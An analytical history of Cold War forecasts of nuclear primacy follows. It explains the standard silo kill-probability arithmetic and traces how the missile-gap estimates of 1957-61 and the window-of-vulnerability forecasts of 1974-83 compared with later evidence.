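# Past predictions of imminent nuclear primacy and how they fared

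## Nuclear primacy and how a disarming strike is estimated

Nuclear primacy is the ability of one state to destroy a rival's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike, so that the rival cannot retaliate effectively. A first strike here means a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Since the late 1950s, analysts and governments have repeatedly forecast that new technology would soon put primacy within one side's reach. *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006) argued that the United States was already on the verge of primacy against both Russia and China.

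Primacy is the opposite of mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side has a second-strike capability, meaning it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. The two arsenals need not be equal, as long as enough of each would survive an attack to inflict that damage. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) dates the start of this stalemate between the United States and the Soviet Union to the mid-1960s, when both arsenals had grown too large and too varied to be destroyed with the guidance systems of the day.

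In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways an attacker could prevent a second strike: destroy the opponent's nuclear weapons, cut the command networks that carry the order to fire them, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever is fired. Most forecasts of primacy concern the first, which strategists call counterforce because it targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities.

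Counterforce capability is much harder to estimate than the capability to destroy cities because weapons, unlike cities, can move, be hidden or sheltered under concrete, or leave before the attack arrives. Leitenberg (1985) concluded in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that no arsenal therefore has a fixed amount of counterforce capability. A missile of moderate accuracy and yield may threaten a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch (psi) of blast pressure, but probably no longer does once the owner rebuilds the silo to withstand 2,000 psi.

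### How nuclear forces survive

A silo is an underground concrete structure that holds one intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The attacker can be assumed to know where it is, so its survival depends on its strength, or "hardness", which engineers express as the overpressure (pressure above that of the surrounding air) needed to destroy it. Having many silos also helps, because the attacker must use at least one warhead on each. The United States keeps 400 ICBMs in silos, and the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Delivery Systems* lists the number of targets they present as one of their main contributions to deterrence.

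Mobile launchers, in effect large trucks with a missile on the back, give up most of that armour so that they can move. Crews can hide them under netting or bridges, or in tunnels. Russia and China use them, but the United States does not. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that the reason was political, because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

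Nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) rely on concealment. Seawater blocks nearly all radar and radio waves, so searchers rely mainly on sound in a vast, noisy ocean. Evans and Schwalbe (2017), in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Their Role in Future Nuclear Forces*, judged submarines at sea highly survivable under most conditions and submarines in port highly vulnerable. Bombers on the ground are also easy targets unless crews keep them on high alert, ready to take off on warning. Unlike missiles, they can turn back if the warning proves false.

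An arsenal that is vulnerable in peacetime can become nearly invulnerable a few days into a crisis, once its submarines have gone to sea and its mobile missile launchers have left their garrisons. Anyone estimating the results of a disarming strike has to specify which of these conditions they are assuming.

### The silo calculation

Silos are the part of the problem that arithmetic handles best, and the standard sum is short. The single-shot kill probability (SSKP), the chance that one warhead destroys one silo, is

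SSKP = 1 − 0.5^((LR / CEP)²)

LR is the lethal radius, the greatest distance from the explosion at which the silo would be destroyed. CEP, circular error probable, is the radius within which half the warheads aimed at a point will land. If the two are equal, the probability that one warhead destroys the silo is one half, because half the warheads land within the lethal radius.

Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, derives the formula by making the simplifying assumptions that a warhead destroys a silo if and only if it lands within the lethal radius (LR), and that misses scatter around the target in a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, in every direction. The chance of landing within LR is then 1 − exp(−LR² / 2σ²). CEP is the distance at which this chance is one half, or 1.1774σ, and writing σ in terms of CEP gives the formula above.

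Yield and hardness enter through the lethal radius. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, sets out the usual approximation for the peak overpressure P, in psi, from a nuclear explosion at ground level:

P = 3,300 × Y/r³ + 192 × √(Y/r³)

Here Y is the yield in megatons and r is the distance in thousands of feet. Setting P to the silo's hardness and solving for r gives the lethal radius. For a half-megaton explosion and a 2,000 psi silo, that radius is a little under 300 metres. At pressures this high the first term dominates, so the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield and shrinks roughly with the cube root of the hardness.

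Multiplying the SSKP by the missile's reliability, the chance that it works at all, gives p, the chance that one warhead destroys its silo. With N warheads aimed at the same silo, the chance of destroying it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This formula holds only if each warhead succeeds or fails independently, which is one reason planners would draw the two warheads for a silo from different missiles.

Suppose an attacker faces 100 silos with warheads whose lethal radius and CEP are both 200 metres. The figures are invented.

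| Attack on each silo | Chance of destroying it | Silos left, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One warhead, perfect reliability | 50% | 50 |
| Two warheads, perfect reliability | 75% | 25 |
| Two warheads, 80% reliability | 64% | 36 |
| The same, with yield doubled | 78% | 22 |
| The same, with CEP halved instead | 94% | 6 |

The last two rows show why the history of these forecasts consists largely of arguments about weapon accuracy. The exponent in the formula varies with the two-thirds power of yield and the inverse square of CEP. Doubling the yield therefore multiplies the exponent by about 1.6, while halving the CEP multiplies it by 4. An attacker would need eight times the yield to get the same gain as halving the CEP.

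Better accuracy can only help so much, though, because some warheads fail. Even if every working warhead landed exactly on target, firing two warheads per silo at 80 per cent reliability would leave 4 of the 100 silos intact. These figures are also averages, and with a 94 per cent chance of destroying each silo, the chance of destroying all 100 is about one in 600.

Hardening a silo makes it more likely to survive an attack, but helps less as the attacker's missiles become more accurate. Leitenberg gives the American Minuteman's Mk12A warhead a 97 per cent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 300 psi, 59 per cent at 2,000 psi and 26 per cent at 10,000 psi. Evans and Schwalbe found that the benefit of harder silos declines rapidly once the attacker's CEP falls below 150 feet, or about 46 metres.

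The number of warheads per missile also matters. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires two at each silo uses up his own missiles faster than he destroys his opponent's. Putting several independently targeted warheads on each missile (MIRV) reverses this, because one missile can threaten several silos and each silo may hold several warheads.

### What the calculation leaves out

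In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983), Bunn and Tsipis calculated the effect of a Soviet attack on the 1,000 American Minuteman silos. They used the accuracy that analysts then attributed to Soviet missiles, which later evidence put in doubt. One perfectly reliable warhead had a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and two had an 86 per cent chance. With a more plausible reliability of 75 per cent, the chance for two warheads fell to 72 per cent. They then considered the risks from the attacker's point of view.

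Small errors in a single input had less effect than one might expect. A CEP 10 per cent worse than expected lowered the share of silos destroyed from 72 per cent to 66, and silos 20 per cent harder than expected lowered it to 68. Unfavourable values throughout, combined with some interference between warheads, lowered it to 45. Nobody could test all of these inputs in peacetime. No silo had ever faced a real nuclear explosion, and hardly any test data existed for pressures above 500 psi.

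A more awkward problem is error that many warheads share. The formula assumes that warheads scatter around the target. If the map, the gravity model or the wind estimate is wrong for a whole missile field, every warhead sent there misses in the same direction, and the two-warhead figure no longer holds because it assumes independence. With independent errors, the average result of 2,000 warheads is predictable, but a shared error makes it uncertain because it affects them all at once. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that a shared offset below about 100 metres hardly mattered against silos hardened to 2,000 psi, but they saw no way to rule out a larger one.

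Some of the formula's simplifications, by contrast, barely affect the result. Real silos have no single failure pressure, because a larger weapon's blast lasts longer and does more damage at the same peak pressure. The US Defense Intelligence Agency uses a more elaborate damage function for this reason. Snyder reports that scholars who compared the two methods found that they gave roughly equal results or that the simple one gave slightly fewer surviving silos.

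The calculation differs most from a real attack in its treatment of timing. Two warheads cannot arrive at one silo together, because the first explosion would destroy the second warhead. If the second arrives too soon afterwards, it flies into debris, and the larger particles can take up to 20 minutes to fall. But if the attacker waits, missiles that survived the first wave may be launched before the second arrives. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that 56 per cent of silos would be destroyed if the missiles whose first attacking warhead had failed were launched in the interval. The attacker could try to prevent their escape by exploding more warheads over the missile field to catch them as they rose, a tactic called pindown, but no one has rehearsed either the timed strikes or pindown at scale.

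The defender may not wait even for the first wave to land. In *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, von Hippel (2024) notes that ICBMs take about 30 minutes to arrive and submarine-launched missiles about half that. A state with working radars and satellites can therefore launch under attack, firing its missiles after it detects the incoming ones but before they land. The attacker then hits empty silos. Launching under attack risks starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and it depends on reliable warning. In 1979 the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser thought that American warning systems were not reliable enough.

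Attacking silos and bombers together would have been harder for a Soviet planner to time in 1983. Only submarine missiles could reach the bomber bases before the alert aircraft took off, but they were too inaccurate to destroy silos. Slower ICBMs would have to strike the silos, so explosions on the airfields would give the missile crews about 15 minutes' warning. Bunn and Tsipis expected accurate submarine missiles to weaken this protection, and the United States deployed such a missile, the Trident II, in 1990.

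Some of the factors these estimates omit favour the attacker. An attack on command posts and communications could be far smaller than an attack on silos, and Leitenberg thought it might conceivably prevent a state from using forces that had survived intact. The United States has built in considerable redundancy against this, so that any of five underground control centres, or an aircraft, can launch a given Minuteman. A count of surviving missiles is still only an upper limit on retaliation, and it is very hard to know from outside how far below that limit the real figure would fall.

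The formula hardly applies to submarines at sea or dispersed trucks. A truck is fairly easy to destroy once the attacker knows where it is. The uncertainty is all in finding it, and no equally accepted equation estimates the chance of doing so. Winter-Levy pointed out that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could undo an otherwise perfect attack.

That raises the question of how much retaliation is enough to deter. *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) is an exchange of letters that covers this question. Tom Sauer held that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough, because no foreseeable stake is worth losing a major city. James Wirtz thought that even a remote possibility of retaliation would deter all but the most reckless leaders. Lieber and Press answered that governments took gambles in 1914 and 1941 that led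 to losses far greater than one city. This analogy is weaker than it looks, because those losses built up over years and few of the leaders expected them. Their evidence from the 1950s is better. American leaders then planned an all-out nuclear attack if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent, without being certain that no bomb would reach the United States. They changed the plan only when they expected to lose several cities. Deterrence probably requires more than the possibility that one warhead would get through, but nobody knows how much more.

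### Four claims inside a forecast

A forecast of primacy usually contains four claims: that one side will have the capability for a disarming strike, that it will have it by a stated date, that its rival will not close the gap in time, and that it will be able to use the advantage politically. Each claim can fail separately. This report tests each historical case, from the missile gap to the 2006 argument, against all four.

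The kill-probability formula applies only to the first claim, and only for silos. Forecasters generally get their dates by extending a trend. Bunn and Tsipis, for example, observed that missile accuracy had doubled about every seven years, and expected Soviet missiles to be twice as accurate by the late 1980s or the 1990s. Because kill probability depends steeply on CEP, a modest error in the trend can change the predicted date substantially.

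The third claim depends on the rival's budget and engineers as much as the attacker's. Lieber and Press, who take the counterforce threat more seriously than most, conceded in their 2016 article that many countries could make their forces much more survivable "given enough time and motivation". According to von Hippel, Russia and China responded to accurate American missiles by putting a large part of their own on trucks. A forecaster who holds the defender's forces constant is assuming the third claim without arguing for it.

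Analysts have disagreed for decades about the political use of nuclear primacy, partly because some thought a much smaller advantage would be enough. Paul Nitze, a senior American official for much of the Cold War, argued that if Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs, Washington would hesitate to retaliate with the rest for fear of losing its cities. Moscow could then exploit that hesitation in a crisis without firing anything. Critics including Bernard Brodie and McGeorge Bundy replied that no Soviet leader could count on such restraint. In the 2007 letters, Jeffrey Lantis added that overwhelming American superiority had not stopped the nuclear programmes of Iran or North Korea. Lieber and Press cited Berlin and Cuba, where they believe American primacy forced Soviet retreats. They also cited Soviet accounts that Moscow had sent missiles to Cuba to escape that primacy, which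 suggests that such leverage gives the weaker side a strong reason to close the gap.

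## The missile gap and surprise-attack fears, 1957 to 1961

The first widely believed forecast of nuclear primacy had the Soviet Union as the attacker. In October 1957 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Many American analysts expected the Soviets to have hundreds of ICBMs within a few years, well before the United States did. They called the expected American shortfall the missile gap. At the time, the United States relied mainly on Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers, which stood in the open at known air bases.

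### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research institute RAND, argued that deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and not on the number of weapons a state owns. Most commentators at the time thought instead that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other more or less automatically.

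The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter assumed that the ten bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that would fail only inside a bomb crater. He calculated that each bomber would still have only about one chance in a million of surviving if the whole Soviet force were aimed at them.

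A retaliating force, in Wohlstetter's account, has to clear six hurdles:

1. operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without serious accidents or false alarms
2. survive the attack
3. make the decision to retaliate and get the order through
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel
5. get past fighters and missile defences
6. destroy its targets even if the enemy has sheltered or evacuated them

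Solving one problem often makes another harder. Spreading bombers over more bases helps them survive, but the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add bases. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, including tankers and other support, and that one $16 million missile might destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the cost ratio favored the attacker by at least ten to one. Keeping bombers in the air was expensive too. Congressional testimony from 1956 implied that about 4 per cent of them were flying at any time, some without bombs, though many people believed the figure was a third.

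Wohlstetter was also cautious about two missiles then in development, the silo-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. He expected both to do well at surviving an attack. But he thought an attacker might cut communications with the submarines, and both missiles were too small to carry many decoys or a large warhead. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters. If the city had shelters that could withstand 100 psi, killing half would take about 60 such weapons.

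Wohlstetter concluded that the United States might lack the power to deter an attack "at critical junctures in the 1960's", but gave no firm date. He argued in part that Soviet leaders might accept heavy losses, since their country had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. That argument looks weak, because by 1961 American planners expected the forces on alert alone to kill 37 per cent of the Soviet population. However, their estimate assumed that those forces would get off the ground, which Wohlstetter doubted.

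### The forecasts and the count

American intelligence had made a similar mistake a few years earlier. At a 1955 air show, the Soviet Air Force flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand more than once, and observers concluded it might have 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of these estimates, American analysts overstated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957. The Soviet Union eventually built fewer than 100 bombers of that type.

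The missile forecasts rested on equally thin evidence. In December 1957 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after its first ones became operational, and 500 within two or at most three years (CIA 1957). The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* put the date for 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962. These were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce if Soviet leaders gave the programme very high priority, as the CIA believed they had.

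Later forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the joint written judgments of the US intelligence agencies. The agencies disagreed so much that the estimates are full of dissents. The State Department has since published several of them.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1961 | Mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
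| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | 50 | 250 |

The August 1960 figures for 1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The August estimate, published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, came closest to dating a disarming strike. If the Air Force was right about the Soviet programme, a single Soviet salvo would be highly likely to severely damage most SAC bomber bases by about mid-1961. On the CIA's figures, the Soviet Union would have that capability late in 1961.

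According to the same document, however, nobody had positively identified a single operational launch site or any troops training to use one. The Army's intelligence chief thought this absence was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart reasoned from motive instead, believing that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority and would build whatever it took to get it. The outside analysts of Team B would make a similar argument in 1976.

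Most agencies did not think even the higher numbers amounted to primacy. The February 1960 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, considered a hypothetical Soviet force of 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, more than twice what anyone expected. An attack by that force would still leave the United States with the bombers then in the air, some hardened missiles, and the carriers and submarines at sea. Most agencies thought Soviet planners would not consider that result decisive, though the Air Force again dissented.

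Satellite photographs settled most of the argument over the missile gap. In June 1961 an American satellite found a deployed Soviet ICBM complex for the first time, near Yur'ya, and the CIA (1961) counted four launch areas there with two pads each. By September, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the majority had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The majority judged that the first Soviet ICBM worked but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better one. A later estimate in the State Department collection put the total deployment of that first missile at four launchers.

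The majority forecast of February 1960, made only about a year and a half ahead, was therefore 6 to 20 times the actual number. Even the Army and Navy figure was at least twice the actual number. The analysts had been right about Soviet technical ability, and the majority had correctly seen no sign of a crash programme, but they wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would build its first missile in large numbers.

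### The American advantage and the first-strike study

The new count meant that if either side was close to being able to disarm the other in 1961, it was the United States. This mattered because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was threatening to give East Germany control of access to West Berlin. President Kennedy's only plan for nuclear war was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. It would have used up to 2,258 aircraft and missiles carrying 3,423 weapons against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, and its planners expected it to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. Because the Soviet Union would see so large an attack coming, they also expected at least 16 million American deaths.

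In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* on 5 September, Carl Kaysen (1961), an economist on the White House staff, proposed a much smaller first strike in case a war in Europe went badly. He ruled out missiles as too few and too unreliable. He counted 88 aim points for bombers: 46 home bases of the Soviet bomber force, 26 staging bases it would need to reach the United States, and 16 points at no more than eight ICBM sites. Bombers could hit the staging bases an hour later, which left 62 points for the initial attack. About a third of the bombers could each hit two of these, so 41 bombers would be enough, with no more than 15 minutes between the first bomb and the last. Allowing for a quarter of the aircraft to drop out on the way, the raid needed 55.

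The bombers would cross the border at low altitude and at scattered points, where Soviet radar was weak. Kaysen expected fewer than a million Soviet deaths, perhaps not much more than 500,000. He thought there was "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success" and asked for a proper operational study to check.

The uncertainties he listed explain much of the reluctance that followed. The Soviet Union might have more missile sites than anyone knew about. Its bombers might have moved to other bases or already be in the air, and its missile submarines might be at sea. He called the allowance for aircraft lost on the way "quite arbitrary", and it included no losses to Soviet air defences. If only a few megatons reached American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, mainly because so many lived in New York and Chicago.

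Europe was more exposed to Soviet retaliation than the United States. The September estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO countries. Kaysen left these for later waves, or hoped that the threat to Soviet cities would stop Khrushchev from firing them. Even if a raid had destroyed every Soviet weapon that could reach the United States, the remaining missiles could have destroyed several allied capitals.

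According to William Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), Kennedy then asked his commanders whether a limited first strike was feasible, and met them on 20 September. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, doubted that the Soviet Union had as few as 20 ICBM pads. He also advised that if war became inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had found the key Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy did not respond to that advice, but he asked how quickly Soviet crews could launch. The answer was up to three hours from routine standby, but only 5 to 10 minutes if the crews were on alert and the missiles fuelled.

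That answer is a serious problem for the plan. A raid with a 15-minute spread between bombs might well catch crews on routine standby, but Kaysen's scenario began with a losing ground war in Europe, when Soviet crews would most likely have been on alert. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let the proposal drop in October.

In September 1963 a secret committee briefed Kennedy on what would follow if either side attacked first, and estimated 30 million American casualties. Kennedy concluded that pre-emption was "not possible for us" (National Security Archive, 2019), but the option stayed in the war plan.

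Historians disagree about how real the advantage was and how seriously Kennedy considered using it. The American Prospect (1994) describes a large and growing lead in 1961 and credits the United States with 185 ICBMs, probably by mistake, since Kaysen's tables show 189 ballistic missiles of all kinds, only 79 of them ICBMs. The lead was still at least three to one. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that the administration "strongly considered" a first strike over Berlin and that Moscow was right to suspect it. Burr says that officials considered one briefly and that Kennedy was more interested in avoiding nuclear war altogether. The surviving documents fit Burr's account better, because they show one staff study, a set of questions and a meeting whose brief record does not mention the plan. Schwarz's point about Moscow holds either way, because Soviet leaders could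 see the American forces but had no access to the memos.

Kaysen reported that military planners widely believed the Soviet Union would always launch some weapons, whatever the United States did. He thought the planners had made this true by planning such a massive attack. Nobody carried out the exercises that might have shown who was right. If it achieved surprise, the United States probably had a real chance of destroying nearly all the Soviet forces that could reach American territory, but it had no way of knowing beforehand that it would succeed.

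### How new forces closed the period

SAC began putting Minuteman missiles into silos in Montana during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 (National Security Archive, 2001). Crews could launch them within seconds, compared with up to 15 minutes for earlier missiles, but the silos mattered even more. The CIA had assumed in 1957 that Soviet ICBMs would have a CEP of about 5 nautical miles, and Kaysen assumed a yield of seven megatons. With those figures, the kill-probability formula gives one missile about a 60 per cent chance of wrecking bombers parked in the open, assuming 3 psi is enough to wreck them, but less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 300 psi. Even with a CEP of 2 nautical miles, the chance of destroying the silo is only about 9 per cent.

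The United States also had 80 Polaris missiles at sea or about to go to sea, and the Soviet Union had no good way to find them. Both systems cleared Wohlstetter's second hurdle, surviving an attack, so comfortably that the Soviet Union could no longer hope to disarm the United States by building a few hundred inaccurate missiles. Neither system removed all of his later hurdles.

Soviet forces took longer to become secure. Crews had to roll the second Soviet ICBM, the R-16, out of a hangar, raise it and fuel it before launch, according to The Space Review. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (March 1963) predicted that the Soviet Union would add hardened ICBMs and missiles that submarines could fire while submerged, and that it would have 205 to 235 ICBM launchers by mid-1964. By October 1972, it had 1,527 ICBM launchers and another 516 launchers on submarines,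 according to a declassified estimate on The Black Vault.

In *Hope Springs Eternal*, a study of how each side judged the nuclear balance, Milne (2017) concludes that the technical basis for a durable stalemate was in place by the early to mid-1960s. If so, the American advantage lasted perhaps two to five years. Milne also found that neither government ever fully accepted that the stalemate would last, and both kept looking for a way to escape it.

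### The four claims

The missile-gap forecast overestimated Soviet capability, so its date was also wrong. Even if the Soviet Union had built the predicted missiles, the American response would have made the forecast fail. The February 1960 estimate had already noted that hardened American silos would sharply raise the number of missiles a Soviet attacker needed after 1961. Khrushchev tried to use the supposed lead politically by boasting of missiles he did not have, but he dropped his Berlin deadline on 17 October 1961 without getting the treaty he had demanded.

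The American advantage is harder to assess as a prediction because hardly anyone had forecast it. Washington spent the late 1950s preparing for a Soviet advantage, and recognised its own lead only when reconnaissance photographs came in. It was plausible but unproven that the United States could disarm the Soviet Union with a first strike, and the Soviet build-up then removed any such capability.

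The political usefulness of the lead is still disputed. On 21 October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American nuclear strength and hinted that Washington knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Khrushchev had retreated over the deadline four days earlier, so the speech cannot explain his retreat, but the imbalance itself might, since he already knew how few missiles he had. A year later he was putting missiles in Cuba, and Schwarz regards the American missiles in Turkey as a key reason.

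## The window of vulnerability as forecast, 1974 to 1983

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, but each carried only one warhead, so an attack on American silos would have used up missiles faster than it destroyed them. That changed in 1974, when the Soviet Union began to deploy missiles with multiple, independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). Over the next few years many American analysts and officials came to expect that a small part of the Soviet missile force would soon be able to destroy nearly all American ICBMs. They called the period when the United States would be exposed the "window of vulnerability".

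### Why the new missiles caused alarm

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) lists three new Soviet missiles, given here by their American names: the SS-17 with four warheads, the SS-19 with six, and the SS-18 with eight, later ten. The United States had deployed MIRVs first, and by the mid-1970s it had finished installing its three-warhead Minuteman III. Its ICBMs then carried about 2,200 warheads, but the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. In 1974 American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 7,000 to 14,000 by the mid-1980s.

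The Soviet missiles were also bigger. Analysts compared missiles by throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry to its target, because more throw-weight allows larger warheads or more of them. One projection of the time, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, had Soviet ICBM throw-weight rising from 6–7 million pounds to 10–12 million, enough for about 7,000 warheads of one to two megatons each. The choice of measure was already political. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that in early 1974 the Soviet Union led in throw-weight by up to 120 per cent, while the United States had almost twice as many warheads on its missiles. The Harvard professor Paul Doty remarked that American hawks cited the throw-weight figure and doves cited the warhead figure.

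James Schlesinger, the defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, worried that the United States could not reply in kind to a Soviet attack on its missile silos. According to the Defense Department's official history, he considered the 656 American submarine missiles essentially useless against the 1,360 Soviet silos because the warheads on Poseidon, the newest of these missiles, were too small and inaccurate. He thought strategic stability would gradually break down if the Soviet Union could destroy American silos while only the ICBMs in them could threaten Soviet silos.

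### The forecast in steps

By the late 1970s the argument had a standard form:

1. The Soviet Union fires about 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs and destroys some 90 per cent of the American ICBMs, while avoiding cities.
2. The president still has submarine missiles and bombers. The submarine missiles cannot destroy silos and the bombers take hours to arrive, so the only prompt reply is an attack on Soviet cities.
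3. The Soviet Union has almost 1,200 ICBMs left and would answer by destroying American cities.
4. The president therefore does not reply.
5. Soviet leaders know all this beforehand, so they can take greater risks in a crisis without firing anything.

The 210 SS-18s, with ten warheads each, would carry 2,100 warheads, enough for two on each of the roughly 1,050 American silos. The kill-probability formula can test whether such an attack would work, but not the other steps, which are predictions about how a president would behave and what Soviet leaders would believe about him.

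The forecasters also predicted less than nuclear primacy. They expected a Soviet strike on one part of the American arsenal to have the political effect of a strike on all of it, but none of them expected the Soviet Union to destroy the American submarines at sea.

### Nitze's version

The best-known advocate of the forecast was Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who had spent five years negotiating with the Soviet Union in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes his version. After the strike on the silos, Soviet leaders would in effect tell the president to surrender or die. They would already have evacuated or sheltered their city populations, so an American reply would kill fewer people than planners had assumed and would lead to perhaps 100 million American deaths. Nitze thought a surrender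 extremely unlikely, but he feared that the mere possibility would embolden Soviet leaders, and that the United States would have to back down in a later crisis as the Soviet Union had over Cuba in 1962.

Much of this depended on civil defence. In a January 1976 article, reprinted in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), Nitze estimated that the Soviet Union spent about $1 billion a year on it and the United States about $80 million. According to a Soviet manual, evacuation and shelter would limit casualties to 3 or 4 per cent of the population even after a direct attack on cities. Nitze conceded that this might be too optimistic but took it as evidence that Soviet leaders thought they could survive a nuclear war. In July 1976, at a meeting with Jimmy Carter, then running for president, he cited a study in which American retaliation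 in the mid-1980s would kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Harold Brown and Cyrus Vance, later Carter's secretaries of defense and state, objected that this was a worst case and that its assumptions about shelters and American targeting were doubtful.

Nitze judged the nuclear balance by what each side would have left after both had attacked the other's forces. He wanted the United States to be strong enough that, even if the Soviet Union struck first, the result would be too even to tempt it. He added up the throw-weight of the surviving missiles and bombers, and his charts showed an immense Soviet lead within ten years. The intelligence agencies adopted similar measures around 1976 and 1977 and dropped them in 1981.

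Nitze's reasoning is clearest in a 1974 illustration from *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*. He assumed that it took 2,000 pounds of throw-weight to destroy a hardened target, 3,500 pounds to catch bombers in flight over each 400 square miles of sky, and 15,000 pounds to disable a submarine somewhere in a 300-square-mile patch of sea. An attack on 1,200 hardened points, 400,000 square miles of airspace and 100 patches of sea would then need about 7.4 million pounds. (Nitze's own total is 6.9 million because he rounded the bomber figure down.) He expected the Soviet Union to have at least 10 million pounds and perhaps 15 million, which would leave up to half in reserve.

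Nitze warned that the numbers were only illustrative, but they show what is wrong with the measure. The submarine figure holds only if the attacker knows roughly where each submarine is, and finding submarines is the difficult part. Accuracy matters much more than throw-weight for destroying silos. A lead in surviving throw-weight matters little if the other side can still destroy every city it aims at. Nitze's own figures for 1979 left room for such retaliation. He told a senator that a Soviet first strike would destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs, 50 per cent of bombers and 35 per cent of submarine missiles. The submarine force had about 5,000 warheads in the early 1980s, so at that rate more than 3,000 would have survived.

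### How the estimates of accuracy moved

When the new Soviet missiles first appeared, the intelligence agencies agreed that the missiles' CEP was no better than 0.25 nautical miles (about 470 metres). They thought the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might achieve 280 metres. On those figures, the Soviet Union would probably not be able to destroy silos on a large scale until the mid-to-late 1980s.

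In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts, known as Team B, examine the same raw intelligence as the government's analysts. Nitze was a member of the team. According to von Hippel, the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of hawkish experts and former officials who rejected the agencies' view of Soviet missile accuracy, had pressed for the exercise. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, wrote the final report, and someone leaked it to the press soon after Carter won the November election.

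Team B had only a modest effect on the accuracy estimate. Later National Intelligence Estimates generally assumed a CEP of about 400 metres. The larger change came after October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of all three missiles. Podvig thinks American analysts mistook these for the next generation of missiles, arriving several years earlier than expected. The analysts estimated the improved missiles' CEP at 220 to 280 metres, but the figure later found in Soviet records was 350 to 400.

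The table uses the kill-probability formula to show how much each revision mattered. It assumes a half-megaton warhead, a silo hardened to 2,000 psi and, in the last column, missiles that work 85 per cent of the time.

| CEP | Basis | One working warhead destroys the silo | Two warheads, 85% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 470 m | Consensus in 1974 | 24% | 36% |
| 400 m | Estimates after Team B | 31% | 46% |
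| 280 m | Improved missiles, cautious figure | 53% | 70% |
| 220 m | Improved missiles, high figure | 71% | 84% |

Team B's revision still left more than half the silos standing. Under the new figures for the improved missiles, a poor attack became a fairly good one. Team B probably changed the agencies' view of Soviet intentions more than their estimates of missile accuracy. Its members argued that Moscow wanted a first-strike capability, and the agencies soon wrote that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Readers who accepted that had less reason to favor low estimates of Soviet missile accuracy when the evidence was uncertain.

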